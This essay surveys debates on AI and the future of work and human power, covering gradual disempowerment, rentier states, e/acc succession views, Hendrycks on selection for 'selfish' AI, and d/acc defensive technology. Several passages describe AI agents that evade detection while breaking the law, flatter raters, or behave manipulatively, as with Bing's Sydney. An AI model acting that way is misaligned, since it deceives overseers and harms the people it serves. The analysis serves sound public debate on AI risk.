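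Alex Bryson and George MacKerron used a phone app to ask tens of thousands of Britons how they felt at random moments, and found that people felt worse during paid work than during any of the other 39 activities except being ill in bed. Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, contrasts mainstream economists, who think work gives life meaning and want technology to assist workers, with "post-work" writers, who think work under capitalism is always meaningless and want to automate it all. Each side has some evidence, because people can dislike most hours of a job and still be worse off without it.

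Much of the harm may come from being out of work while everyone else has a job. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied when they retired, although little changed in their daily lives except that they were no longer expected to work. Andrew Clark found that unemployment hurts British men less in regions where it is common. If AI replaced all workers, this part of the harm might largely disappear.

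An experiment in a Bangladeshi refugee camp suggests that people would still do some work even if AI could do it. Most of the Rohingya who live there can't legally take a job, so being out of work is normal. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues studied 745 refugees, offering one group simple paid work for two months and giving another the same money without requiring work. Those who worked felt considerably better, while the money alone made little difference. Two thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. But people in a camp have few other ways to fill their days, and a rich society without work could offer far more.

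A universal income could pay for clubs, classes and travel, which would replace the routine and companionship of a job. Being needed is harder to replace, and Pope Leo XIV thinks that people need work for more than its wage. Restrepo writes that "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse" today, but that nobody would notice after AGI. Most people are indispensable to a few others rather than to the economy. A retired grandmother who looks after her grandchildren on Tuesdays, for example, would certainly be missed. But a single man who has moved to a new city for his job may have nobody there who depends on him except the people at work.

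## Whether people keep power and a place in the future

People whose work a government needs can put pressure on it by going on strike. In August 1980 strikers occupied the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk, and strikes spread across Poland. The communist government, whose soldiers had shot striking shipyard workers ten years earlier, gave in and allowed an independent trade union, largely because it couldn't run the economy without the strikers. If robots had been able to build the ships, the strikers would have had much less to bargain with. People whose work is no longer needed may therefore lose influence, even if the state replaces their income in full.

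### From lost work to lost influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could happen. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. In this account, the loss can happen without any AI system plotting against people or disobeying its owner.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people tolerably well. People achieve this partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the researchers think it may matter even more that none of these systems can run without human work and thought, so whoever is in charge has to keep people healthy, educated and fairly willing to cooperate. AI that took over the work and the thinking would remove that need. It would also weaken the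 deliberate methods, since people without jobs have no work to withhold in a strike.

**The economy.** American consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and workers receive about 60 per cent of national income. Companies make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, which most of them earn by working. If wages collapsed, people might still live comfortably on investments or state payments while their share of the economy shrank. If households' wealth grew by 5 per cent a year while the economy grew by 18 per cent, the rate reached in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, after 20 years households would be 2.7 times as rich but the economy would be 27 times as large, so their share would have fallen by nine tenths. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people can't afford necessities. If the price of land rose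 as fast as the economy, the same households could buy only a tenth as much land.

Somebody would have to own the rest, and today owners are people or organisations that people control. So most likely a few people's share would grow while most people's would shrink. Kulveit and colleagues reply that even the owners may lose control, because firms that wait for human approval will fall behind firms that let AI decide.

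A culture's beliefs and customs have so far needed people to carry them, which limits how much they can harm those people. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, forbade sex and so depended on converts and adopted children. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have a handful today. If AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on ideas among themselves, an idea could keep spreading however much it harmed its human followers.

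Kulveit and colleagues see a small early case in Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users published their conversations with it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from another company, could then behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It also says that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The experimental evidence is less clear. When researchers gave tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election, the users' political attitudes hardly changed. In a later experiment on X, people who saw fewer hostile political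 posts for ten days felt slightly warmer towards the other party.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed. A government with automated weapons wouldn't need soldiers who could refuse such orders, and automated surveillance could help it stop protests before they grew. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would also lose less if its citizens stopped working.

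Kulveit and colleagues argue that these three systems may not correct one another, because influence can flow either way. States regulate companies, but companies also lobby states. A remedy in one system can also move the problem to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens lose the leverage they had as taxpayers, and the government can threaten to cut off their income. If it controls what they may read to protect them from manipulative AI, it gains power over their opinions.

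This is a good reason not to rely on one remedy, but it doesn't show that all of them would fail. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence politicians and the public. The industry eventually lost much of that fight, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 10 per cent now. But that took half a century, and AI may change the economy much faster.

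### States that live on oil

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, support a similar argument with a comparison to rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power, by voting or by revolt. A government that lives on oil earns little from building a better school. Drago and Laine expect the same of governments that live on AI, and call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. They expect it to be stronger than the effect of oil, because AI doesn't run out and could also replace the soldiers and officials whom an oil state still needs.

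Norway is the obvious counterexample, with one of the world's highest standards of living and an oil fund that benefits the whole population. Drago and Laine reply that few countries could copy it. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil.

They list Norway among the states that earn most of their income from resources, but report that oil supplies only about 30 per cent of its government's revenue, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Norway therefore still needs its citizens to work and pay tax. Its example is good evidence that a democracy can share a windfall fairly, but we can infer little from it about whether a democracy would do so if it could manage without its taxpayers.

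Oman is a harder case for Drago and Laine, because its citizens can't vote out their sultan. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both dictatorships that received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog found that oil-rich rulers who face a serious threat of revolt tend to buy support with welfare, and Oman's sultan faced a rebellion when he took power. Drago and Laine answer that AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove that threat, and rulers could then withdraw the welfare.

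The comparison is easy to exaggerate. *Position* (2026), which urges governments to tax the use of AI before they lose the incentive to do so, says that most citizens of Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. For Oman, the fall in child deaths alone makes that hard to believe. Political scientists also disagree about whether oil keeps dictators in power. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods, some back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that an effect does appear after the 1970s, when governments took over oil profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies.

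Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study that found most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but countries with fairly strong democracies did not. Botswana fits the pattern despite being much poorer than Norway. It was already a democracy when geologists found its diamonds in 1967, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence. If AI works the same way, people will be much safer securing their rights before their government stops needing them.

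### Could people keep control?

One hope is that people will own the machines. Someone who holds a share of every company, and reinvests what it earns, would keep pace with an AI economy without working. But the poorest half of the world's adults own almost nothing, and even the rich can hold the wrong assets. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and lost power to factory owners. The aristocrats stayed rich for a long time, so the example is more worrying for people who want influence than for people who want a comfortable life. Owners also need courts and police to enforce their property rights, so they depend on whoever controls the state.

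People may also keep the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents should operate through a special kind of company. In response to the objection that these companies might come to control much of the economy, it argues that governments could tax them and compensate people who lose their jobs, and that "humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI".

Pensioners are good evidence for this view. Most do no paid work, so they can't strike, and no army depends on them. Yet Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve older Americans, take about a third of the federal budget. But pensioners live among workers who love their parents and expect to grow old themselves, and a government couldn't abolish elections to save on pensions unless those workers put up with it. Nobody knows how well the vote would protect people if no voter's work mattered.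 Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them, write their laws and explain what the laws meant.

AI could also make citizens more powerful. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that poor Americans got too little legal help, or none, for 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems. A tenant with a good AI lawyer is much better off than one with no lawyer, even if her landlord has an AI lawyer too. Kulveit and colleagues themselves want AI "delegates" to represent people's interests in decisions too fast or complex for them to follow. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs to build models that serve their individual users. The company has since joined Thinking Machines, another AI company, according to MATS's *Luke Drago*.

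*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, so those who use AI well may keep their influence for some time. The study checked 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, values or actions, and found a severe risk of this in fewer than one in a thousand. Following the AI's advice didn't count by itself, just as a patient who takes her doctor's advice hasn't lost control of her life. The low rate is reassuring about today's chatbots, but it is little evidence about Kulveit and colleagues' main worry, that people could lose their place in institutions even if every conversation were harmless.

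No step in the argument is inevitable, and its proponents agree. Drago and Laine want to change the incentives by building AI that makes workers more productive, spreading it widely and strengthening democracy. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, for example by measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight and taxing AI's profits. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies and armies still needed people, much of the danger would pass. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the outcome as certain, but accelerationists can't rely on it because they want uninterrupted progress.

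The harder problem is that each remedy involves a sacrifice, and companies and countries that make it may fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps unless many countries adopt them. Mowshowitz, who praises their paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, knows of no good solution and thinks all the known options "seem horrible".

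Accelerationists often fear that a government or a single company will monopolise AI, and they see free competition as the protection. Competition does protect against a monopolist, but the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe comes from competition itself and could arise even with thousands of AI companies and no dictator.

People can use AI for important decisions without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines losing control as permanently losing any realistic means to change the objectives and the rules. Voters in many countries leave interest rates to a central bank, for instance, but their parliaments can still change the bank's instructions or abolish it. By this standard, handing a task to AI is much less dangerous if people can take it back, and they need to check from time to time that they still can. A hospital that dismissed all its radiologists might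 keep the right to stop using AI to read scans, but it would have nobody left to read them.

### Machines as heirs

All of this assumes that losing control would be bad for humanity. Some people disagree because they think machines could be worthy successors. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord care about spreading intelligence and consciousness and don't mind whether brains or chips produce them. Verdon and some others in the movement, who call themselves post-humanists, think consciousness will have to move into machines to reach the stars, and they want to speed this up. Not every accelerationist agrees. Andreessen promises in his manifesto that people will always be the masters of technology.

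The founders argue that people wouldn't exist if every earlier species had feared the species that branched off from it. But people can be glad to exist without thinking that Neanderthals should have welcomed *Homo sapiens*. Most people alive today also wouldn't have been born without the Second World War, because their parents or grandparents would have met other people or had children at other times, but that doesn't make the war good or a reason to start another.

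Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, reaches a similar view for different reasons. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AI or AI-enhanced people will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. He said that no authority speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can decide to stop. He expects researchers to work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and the most intelligent beings to gain the most resources and power over time. Sutton thinks people can choose to regard these successors as their offspring and be proud of them.

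The last of these steps is the weakest. Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence simply meant the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Presidents and billionaires are rarely the cleverest people in their countries, and they have power because other people and institutions support them. Still, gorillas are stronger than people and survive only because people let them, so a large enough gap in intelligence may matter more than the gaps between people. Even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, people don't have to be proud of it, and they can still try to postpone it, as doctors do with death.

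### What competition might remove

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom described two ways in which competition could produce ever more capable societies with little or nothing of value in them. In one, people who have copied their minds into computers begin delegating mental tasks to specialised programs, much as people now leave arithmetic to calculators. The more tasks they delegate, the faster they work, so those who delegate most displace the rest. Eventually only programs are left and nobody experiences anything, a situation Bostrom later compared to a Disneyland without children.

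In the other future, minds remain conscious but stop enjoying themselves. Humour, music and dancing may have evolved partly as ways to show off health and intelligence. If future minds could prove their abilities more easily, for example by letting others inspect their code, a mind that spent time dancing would fall behind one that only worked. Eventually all the successful minds might do only drudgery. Bostrom described both futures, without predicting either, to show that evolution doesn't necessarily lead to anything good, however complex or intelligent its products become.

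In response to the first scenario, the founders of e/acc write that there is no need to worry about "zombies", meaning intelligent systems without consciousness, because conscious minds would outcompete them. This would follow if consciousness did something useful that nothing else could do as efficiently. Consciousness may well do something useful in animals, but other systems might do the same thing without it, just as aircraft fly without the feathers that help birds fly. People also do many difficult things with little conscious attention, as when an experienced driver follows a familiar road while thinking about dinner. Nobody knows whether current AI systems are conscious, but if they aren't, then systems without consciousness can already compete with people at writing software and translating books.

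The claim also wouldn't help with Bostrom's second scenario, in which the minds are conscious but joyless. Verdon doesn't measure progress by pleasure, so he has little reason to object to a civilisation that lasts and grows without pleasure. Most people would object to it, and the minds living in it might too.

Bostrom thought that under some conditions only worldwide coordination could prevent such outcomes. For example, a single authority could tax the minds that did nothing but compete and support those that lived well. That authority could be a democratic world government, but it would still be the kind of central control that Verdon fears most. He is right that such a government could become a catastrophe. But anyone who rejects all worldwide coordination for that reason has to either accept whatever competition favours or give a better reason than the founders have given to expect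 it to favour minds worth having.

### The same theory with the opposite conclusion

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) relies on the same evolutionary theory as the founders of e/acc, including Fisher's theorem, but concludes that people should restrain the process. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection can occur without genes, as long as there is variation, some resemblance between each version and the last, and a difference in how fast versions spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, since companies adapt them to different tasks, build new ones from old ones and copy those that do best.

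Hendrycks expects the result to be "selfish" AI, meaning AI whose behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. He compares an agent told "don't break the law" with one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has more options and will tend to make more money, so companies will copy it more often.

Small advantages add up quickly when AI changes quickly. Suppose 1 per cent of agents will break the law when it is profitable, and at each update companies make 5 per cent more copies of each of these agents than of each honest one. The lawbreakers would become the majority after 95 updates, which takes less than two years if companies update their agents weekly. If inspectors also caught and withdrew a tenth of the lawbreakers at each update, every 100 lawbreakers would fall to 94.5 (100 × 1.05 × 0.9) while every 100 honest agents remained 100, and the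 lawbreakers would gradually disappear.

The calculation supports Hendrycks's warning about free competition, but it also shows how much depends on what people reward and punish. Dogs, for example, evolved to be friendlier than wolves because people bred them that way. Hendrycks's best reply is that an AI can spread by seeming useful as well as by being useful. A breeder can see which dogs bite, but people who rate an AI's answers can't always tell an honest answer from one that merely agrees with them, so they may select for flattery. He proposes safeguards including a separate program that would act as a conscience and block an agent's immoral actions, an alliance of cooperative AI systems to restrain selfish ones, and regulation. He thinks the methods that work inside a single AI would not be enough without outside institutions.

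Hendrycks also answers those who welcome AI as humanity's heir. He mentions Google's co-founder Larry Page, who according to the physicist Max Tegmark believed that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who isn't troubled that humans "will not remain the crown of creation". Hendrycks replies, much as Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste*, that even they have no reason to hurry, because their future civilisation would lose at most a few galaxies for each year of delay.

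Hendrycks adds that unchecked evolution would be bad for the machines too. Rivals in nature waste effort on arms races, as trees do when they compete for light. A population of cooperators is also unstable, because a few cheats can exploit the rest and multiply. If AI systems can suffer, competition could trap them in endless conflict. Someone who cared about these successors would therefore want to protect them from the competition that e/acc recommends.

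### Could AI minds matter, and would that be enough?

The founders of e/acc may be right that a mind doesn't have to be biological to matter. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines a surgeon who replaces a patient's brain cells one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The patient would behave as before, and it is hard to believe that her experience would fade without her noticing. If her experience would continue, a mind made of chips can be conscious. Others think consciousness depends on being alive, or on a physical structure that ordinary computers lack. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, but only 3 per cent took that view of the AI systems that existed then.

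If such a system could suffer, its pain would be as bad as the same pain in a human. Refusing to care about it only because it runs on silicon would be a prejudice, as e/acc's founders say. But that wouldn't entitle machines to displace people who object. A family of five might get far more out of a large house than the widow who lives there alone. Each of them matters as much as she does, and together they may matter more, but that doesn't give them the right to throw her out.

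Someone who thinks that only total happiness counts could reject this comparison by arguing that if machines could turn the same resources into much more happiness, it would be wrong to leave any to people. In 1974, Nozick used a similar case, the "utility monster", to argue against this view. The monster gets so much more pleasure from everything than people do that, under this view, they would have to sacrifice themselves to it. Most people take the example as a reason to reject the view.

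Even a person who accepts the view would gain very little from displacing anyone. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so people could keep the whole planet while machines used nearly all the rest. In 2021 Carl Shulman and Bostrom compared ways of sharing resources between people and digital minds that benefit far more from the same resources. Giving the digital minds 99.99 per cent would be almost as good for total happiness as giving them everything, and the remaining 0.01 per cent of a vastly richer civilisation could still make people very well off. It would be hard, though, to make sure people kept their share once they had no power to defend it.

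Sutton's comparison with children also supports a peaceful inheritance better than it supports displacement. Parents usually hope their children will outlive and perhaps surpass them, but they don't expect the children to take the house while the parents still live there. A daughter who did so because she was cleverer than her parents would be behaving badly. Pope Leo XIV's warning about treating some lives as less worthy applies too, since a being's usefulness to a growing civilisation is a poor measure of its right to stay alive.

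People could also give up their place willingly, for example by copying their minds into machines or choosing to have no children. If everybody chose this freely, nobody would be forced out, although many would still think it sad. But choices made under competition are often not very free. A man might let AI alter his mind because his employer would otherwise dismiss him. He would have agreed only in the sense that a tenant who can't pay a higher rent agrees to move out.

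## Speeding up some technologies before others

People who fear a few technologies but want most others can try to change the order in which inventions arrive. Bostrom proposed this in a 2002 paper on existential risks and called it differential technological development. He wanted people to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. His example was nanotechnology, machines built at the scale of molecules. He hoped countries would deploy defences against it before many of them could use it as a weapon.

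In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added that if research continues, people will probably develop every important capability that is physically possible. In that case nobody can prevent a dangerous invention for ever, but people may still be able to choose which other technologies they develop first.

### Defences before weapons

Suppose that cheap software for designing new diseases will arrive in ten years, and good defences, such as fast vaccines and clean indoor air, in 15. During the five years in between, the chance of a terrible attack is 2 per cent a year. Four policies would have these results:

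| Policy | Disease design arrives | Defences arrive | Chance of an attack in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | Year 10 | Year 15 | 9.6% |
| Delay both by five years | Year 15 | Year 20 | 9.6% |
| Double the speed of both | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 4.9% |
| Speed up the defences only | Year 10 | Year 10 | None |

Delaying every technology only postpones the dangerous period. Doubling the speed of everything shortens that period, which supports the accelerationists as long as the yearly risk doesn't rise too. Bringing the defences forward by five years eliminates the period without delaying any technology.

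Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Trials and production took most of the year. Someone who wanted defences such as vaccines to arrive first would therefore spend money on factories and faster trials as well as on biology.

### Buterin's programme

A month after Andreessen published his manifesto, Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) answered it with a programme built on the same idea as Bostrom's. Buterin agrees with Andreessen about the benefits of technology, and thinks even a decade's delay is extremely harmful. In his chart of life expectancy, both world wars are small dips compared with a century of gains. But he also thinks the direction of progress matters, and that companies trying to maximise profit won't find the right one automatically,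 so we need "active human intention to choose the directions that we want."

The "d" in d/acc stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin connects these by arguing that people who live where it is hard to attack them, as in the mountains of Switzerland, tend to develop freer governments than people on open plains, who must conquer or be conquered. Technology that favoured defence could give everyone similar protection, and so encourage freer government. The historical evidence is weak, since North Korea is a mostly mountainous dictatorship and Denmark is a flat democracy. But the programme doesn't depend on it, because people have good reason to want protection from disease and fraud under any government.

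Buterin divides defence into four areas:

| Area | What people need protection from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large physical things | Armies, and the collapse of supplies after a disaster | Home solar power, local food production, satellite internet |
| Small physical things | Diseases | Air filters, ultraviolet lamps, wastewater monitoring, fast vaccines |
| Computer security | Attacks that everyone recognises as attacks, such as hacking | Encryption, proofs of identity that reveal nothing else |
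| Information | Claims whose truth people dispute | Community Notes, prediction markets |

Community Notes lets volunteers on the social network X write corrections to misleading posts. The system publishes a correction only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. Buterin likes it because no authority has to decide what is true.

The case for d/acc is strongest in biology, where several imperfect defences can combine into a good one. In a 2024 interview, Buterin imagined a plague in which each patient infects 18 others. It would die out only if people prevented more than about 94 per cent of infections, which no single measure is likely to do. But suppose clean air prevents 70 per cent of infections, early detection 60 per cent of the remainder, and vaccines 60 per cent of what is left. Each patient would then infect 18 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.86 others, and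 the outbreak would shrink. None of these measures needs surveillance or lockdowns. Buterin thought that many such measures would cost governments at most about $5 billion, and complained that people had lost interest in them once they were tired of Covid.

Private investors have put some money into the idea. In 2024 the startup investor Entrepreneur First used the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, to recruit founders of defensive companies, and asked for the option to invest $250,000 in each. But cleaning the air in an office also protects the workers' families, who don't pay for it. Companies will therefore supply less of this protection than people need, and Buterin has spent much of his time on ways to fund such public goods.

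### Why AI is an exception

Buterin would treat superintelligent AI more cautiously than any other technology, because a hostile superintelligence might kill everyone, whereas wars and plagues nearly always leave survivors. He also doubts that a friendly superintelligence would be enough, since people might live comfortably under it but only as pets. AI could also make tyranny harder to escape, he warns, because rulers could use it to watch everybody, including people who live far away from them.

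In 2023, Buterin hoped that people could keep up with machines by working ever more closely with them, perhaps eventually through brain implants. He proposed little else, and Coinspeaker's *Ethereum Co-founder Vitalik Buterin Cites Dangers of AI, Shares Solution* reports that he later admitted the essay contained only "vague appeals" against risky forms of superintelligence.

Buterin became more specific in January 2025, when *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) considered making people legally liable for harm done by AI. According to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, he had in mind those who use an AI system, those who offer it as a service and those who build it. He also suggested making companies liable if an AI took over their machines and used them in a catastrophe. That would give every company a reason to secure its computers, which fits d/acc well.

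Liability is less useful against the largest disasters. A startup worth $10 million has no more to lose from causing $10 billion of damage than from causing $10 million, since either would bankrupt it. A disaster that killed everyone would also leave nobody to sue the company responsible.

If liability rules proved too weak, Buterin would want governments to be able to impose what he calls a "soft pause", cutting the world's industrial computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two to give humanity time to prepare. Large AI chips would need weekly permission from several international bodies. A single permission would cover every chip in the world, so no government could switch off its rivals' machines and keep its own running.

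One critic replied that the plan was naive without military enforcement, and that such enforcement wouldn't happen. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but said that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult. That is true, but it doesn't make his plan workable. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten raises another problem with chip controls. Uranium enrichment is an industrial process that has little to do with consumer products, while AI chips are "omni-use", slightly improved versions of what is in billions of home computers. Buterin's limit to industrial hardware would spare home computers, but it would still shut down most of the data centres that forecast the weather and keep hospital records, unless the planners found a way to exempt them without exempting AI.

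Most recently, Buterin has criticised a proposal known as Plan C, under which AI companies that care about safety would build up a lead, press for a worldwide halt and share power later. He objects that such a race would put decisions about AI in a few hands and make even careful companies distrust one another, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). He would prefer wider access to open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, international oversight, and defences spread across society.

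Two of Buterin's aims conflict here. Open models stop a few companies from controlling AI, but developers can't take a model back once people have downloaded it, even if somebody finds a way to use it to design diseases. The more capable such models become, the more his plan depends on having defences ready first.

### The debate with Verdon

Buterin and Verdon debated this in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast released in March by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. Verdon argued for making progress as quickly as possible, while Buterin wanted to accelerate more carefully, so that people didn't lose control of AI or leave that control to a powerful few.

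Verdon and Buterin agree most about who should have AI. Verdon fears a world government that stifles progress, and Buterin fears any government or company that gets too far ahead of everyone else. Both therefore have reason to favour open-source software, open hardware and AI that people run on their own devices, and they spent a good part of their conversation on these. Verdon's low-energy chips could help if they made it cheap to run a capable model at home.

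Verdon and Buterin disagree more about whether anyone can steer technological progress. Verdon has said elsewhere that nobody has the power to stop it, and that America and China would break any agreement to limit AI. Coinlive reports that in the debate, Buterin said AGI would be safer in eight years than in four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile, but a 400-year delay was unacceptable. He also described some people in a city building advanced technology while others there have no home as an "extremely imbalanced acceleration". He said more computing power can't speed up the kind of progress that takes account of people's circumstances.

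If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, delaying it by four years would lead to about 25 million more deaths. That is 0.3 per cent of the people alive, so by this measure the delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.3 percentage points.

Buterin wasn't sure that humanity could choose the eight-year path even if it wanted to. This concedes a lot to Verdon, but it weakens the case for d/acc less than the case for a pause. If AGI is coming in four years whatever anyone does, people can still use that time to work on vaccines, secure software and air filters.

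### Inventions that need workers

A similar method could protect wages. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Anton Korinek and the Nobel prizewinner Joseph Stiglitz worked out when governments should favour inventions that raise the demand for labour. For example, research money could go to robots that replace warehouse workers or to lifting frames that let each worker carry more.

Their rule is to judge an invention by its effect on workers' incomes as well as on output. An invention scores better if it makes workers more useful, if the workers who gain are poor, and if it cuts the cost of goods that take a lot of labour to produce. Following this rule means losing some output, because companies left to themselves would have chosen the most profitable inventions.

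That price starts low and climbs. Companies have to give up only projects that were barely more profitable than the alternatives at first, and much better ones later. In this invented example, total output starts at 100:

| Research moved to inventions that need workers | Output lost | Workers gain | Owners lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 12 |

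A government could instead tax the owners and give the money to workers. Taxes also waste something, because people change their behaviour to avoid them and the government must pay officials to run them. Suppose each dollar that reaches workers through taxes costs owners $1.25. Moving the first 5 per cent of research costs owners about $1.13 for each dollar that workers gain, so steering is cheaper than taxing. Moving the next 5 per cent costs them about $1.38, so the government should stop at 5 per cent and use taxes for the rest. It should steer no research if taxes waste nothing, and up to 20 per cent if each dollar that reaches workers through taxes costs owners $2.

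Steering is therefore most useful in countries that are bad at redistribution. Many poor countries can't easily tax the owners of AI, who mostly live elsewhere. But these countries also have little influence over what AI companies invent.

Korinek and Stiglitz found that steering becomes more valuable as machines start to push wages down, but less valuable again once labour is worth very little. If steering raises wages by a tenth, a worker earning $40 an hour gains $4 an hour, but a worker whose wage AI has already cut to $2 gains only 20 cents. At that stage, Korinek and Stiglitz would rely on redistribution and direct research towards improving people's lives instead of making their work more productive. Steering to raise wages could ease a long transition, but it can't preserve well-paid work once machines do everything better.

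### Can anyone sort inventions in advance?

The proposals from Bostrom, Buterin, and Korinek and Stiglitz all require somebody to tell good inventions from bad ones, preferably before they exist, but the same invention is often both. In 2017 Canadian scientists revealed that they had built horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by post. The work cost about $100,000 and was intended to produce a safer smallpox vaccine, but it also showed other people roughly how to make smallpox.

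AI can make it very easy to switch a technology from defence to attack. In 2022, researchers at an American drug company reported that they had changed a program for designing medicines so that it selected poisonous molecules instead of rejecting them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be even deadlier. Buterin's own field has the same problem. *Trust Everything*, an essay in favour of defensive technology, acknowledges that a new cryptographic protocol might let a group of attackers coordinate without anyone noticing.

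Even a purely defensive technology can make the world more dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, because a country that could block its enemy's retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Air filters and vaccines are much safer in this respect, since few governments would start a plague just because they were protected from it.

People are also bad at foreseeing what an invention will lead to. The mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a military use for number theory or relativity, and that he expected none for many years. Atomic bombs followed within five years, and armies now use number theory to protect their messages. Effects on workers are no easier to predict. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 saved nearly all the labour of cleaning cotton, but this made the crop so profitable that American planters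 forced many more enslaved people to grow it.

General-purpose AI is the hardest case, because one model can tutor a child, find a flaw in a bank's software and do a clerk's job. When Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied some 5,000 customer-support agents, those with an AI assistant solved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and beginners improved most. By Korinek and Stiglitz's rule, the assistant is an excellent invention. But a company can use much the same model to answer customers without any agents. Safety research is also hard to separate from ordinary progress. Researchers worried about AI safety developed the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which later made chatbots useful enough to sell to millions.

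These difficulties count more against slowing technologies down than against speeding others up. If a government funds an air filter that turns out to be useless, it wastes some money, but if it blocks research that would have produced antibiotics, many people may die without anyone knowing why. A country also benefits from clean air and secure software even if its rivals invest in neither. If it slows down a weapon, or gives up output to protect wages, it may fall behind rivals that don't. People can therefore start on the protective half of d/acc now, and accelerationists have least reason to oppose that half.

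Speeding up some technologies before others may not be enough on its own if AI moves much faster than everything else. Suppose a defence would take three years to build and the danger is four years away. If AI halves the time until the danger arrives but people still need three years to build the defence, the danger will come a year before the defence is ready.

### Calls to pace the frontier

That worry led the leaders of some AI companies to speak in favour of slowing down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and said that progress would still seem fast.

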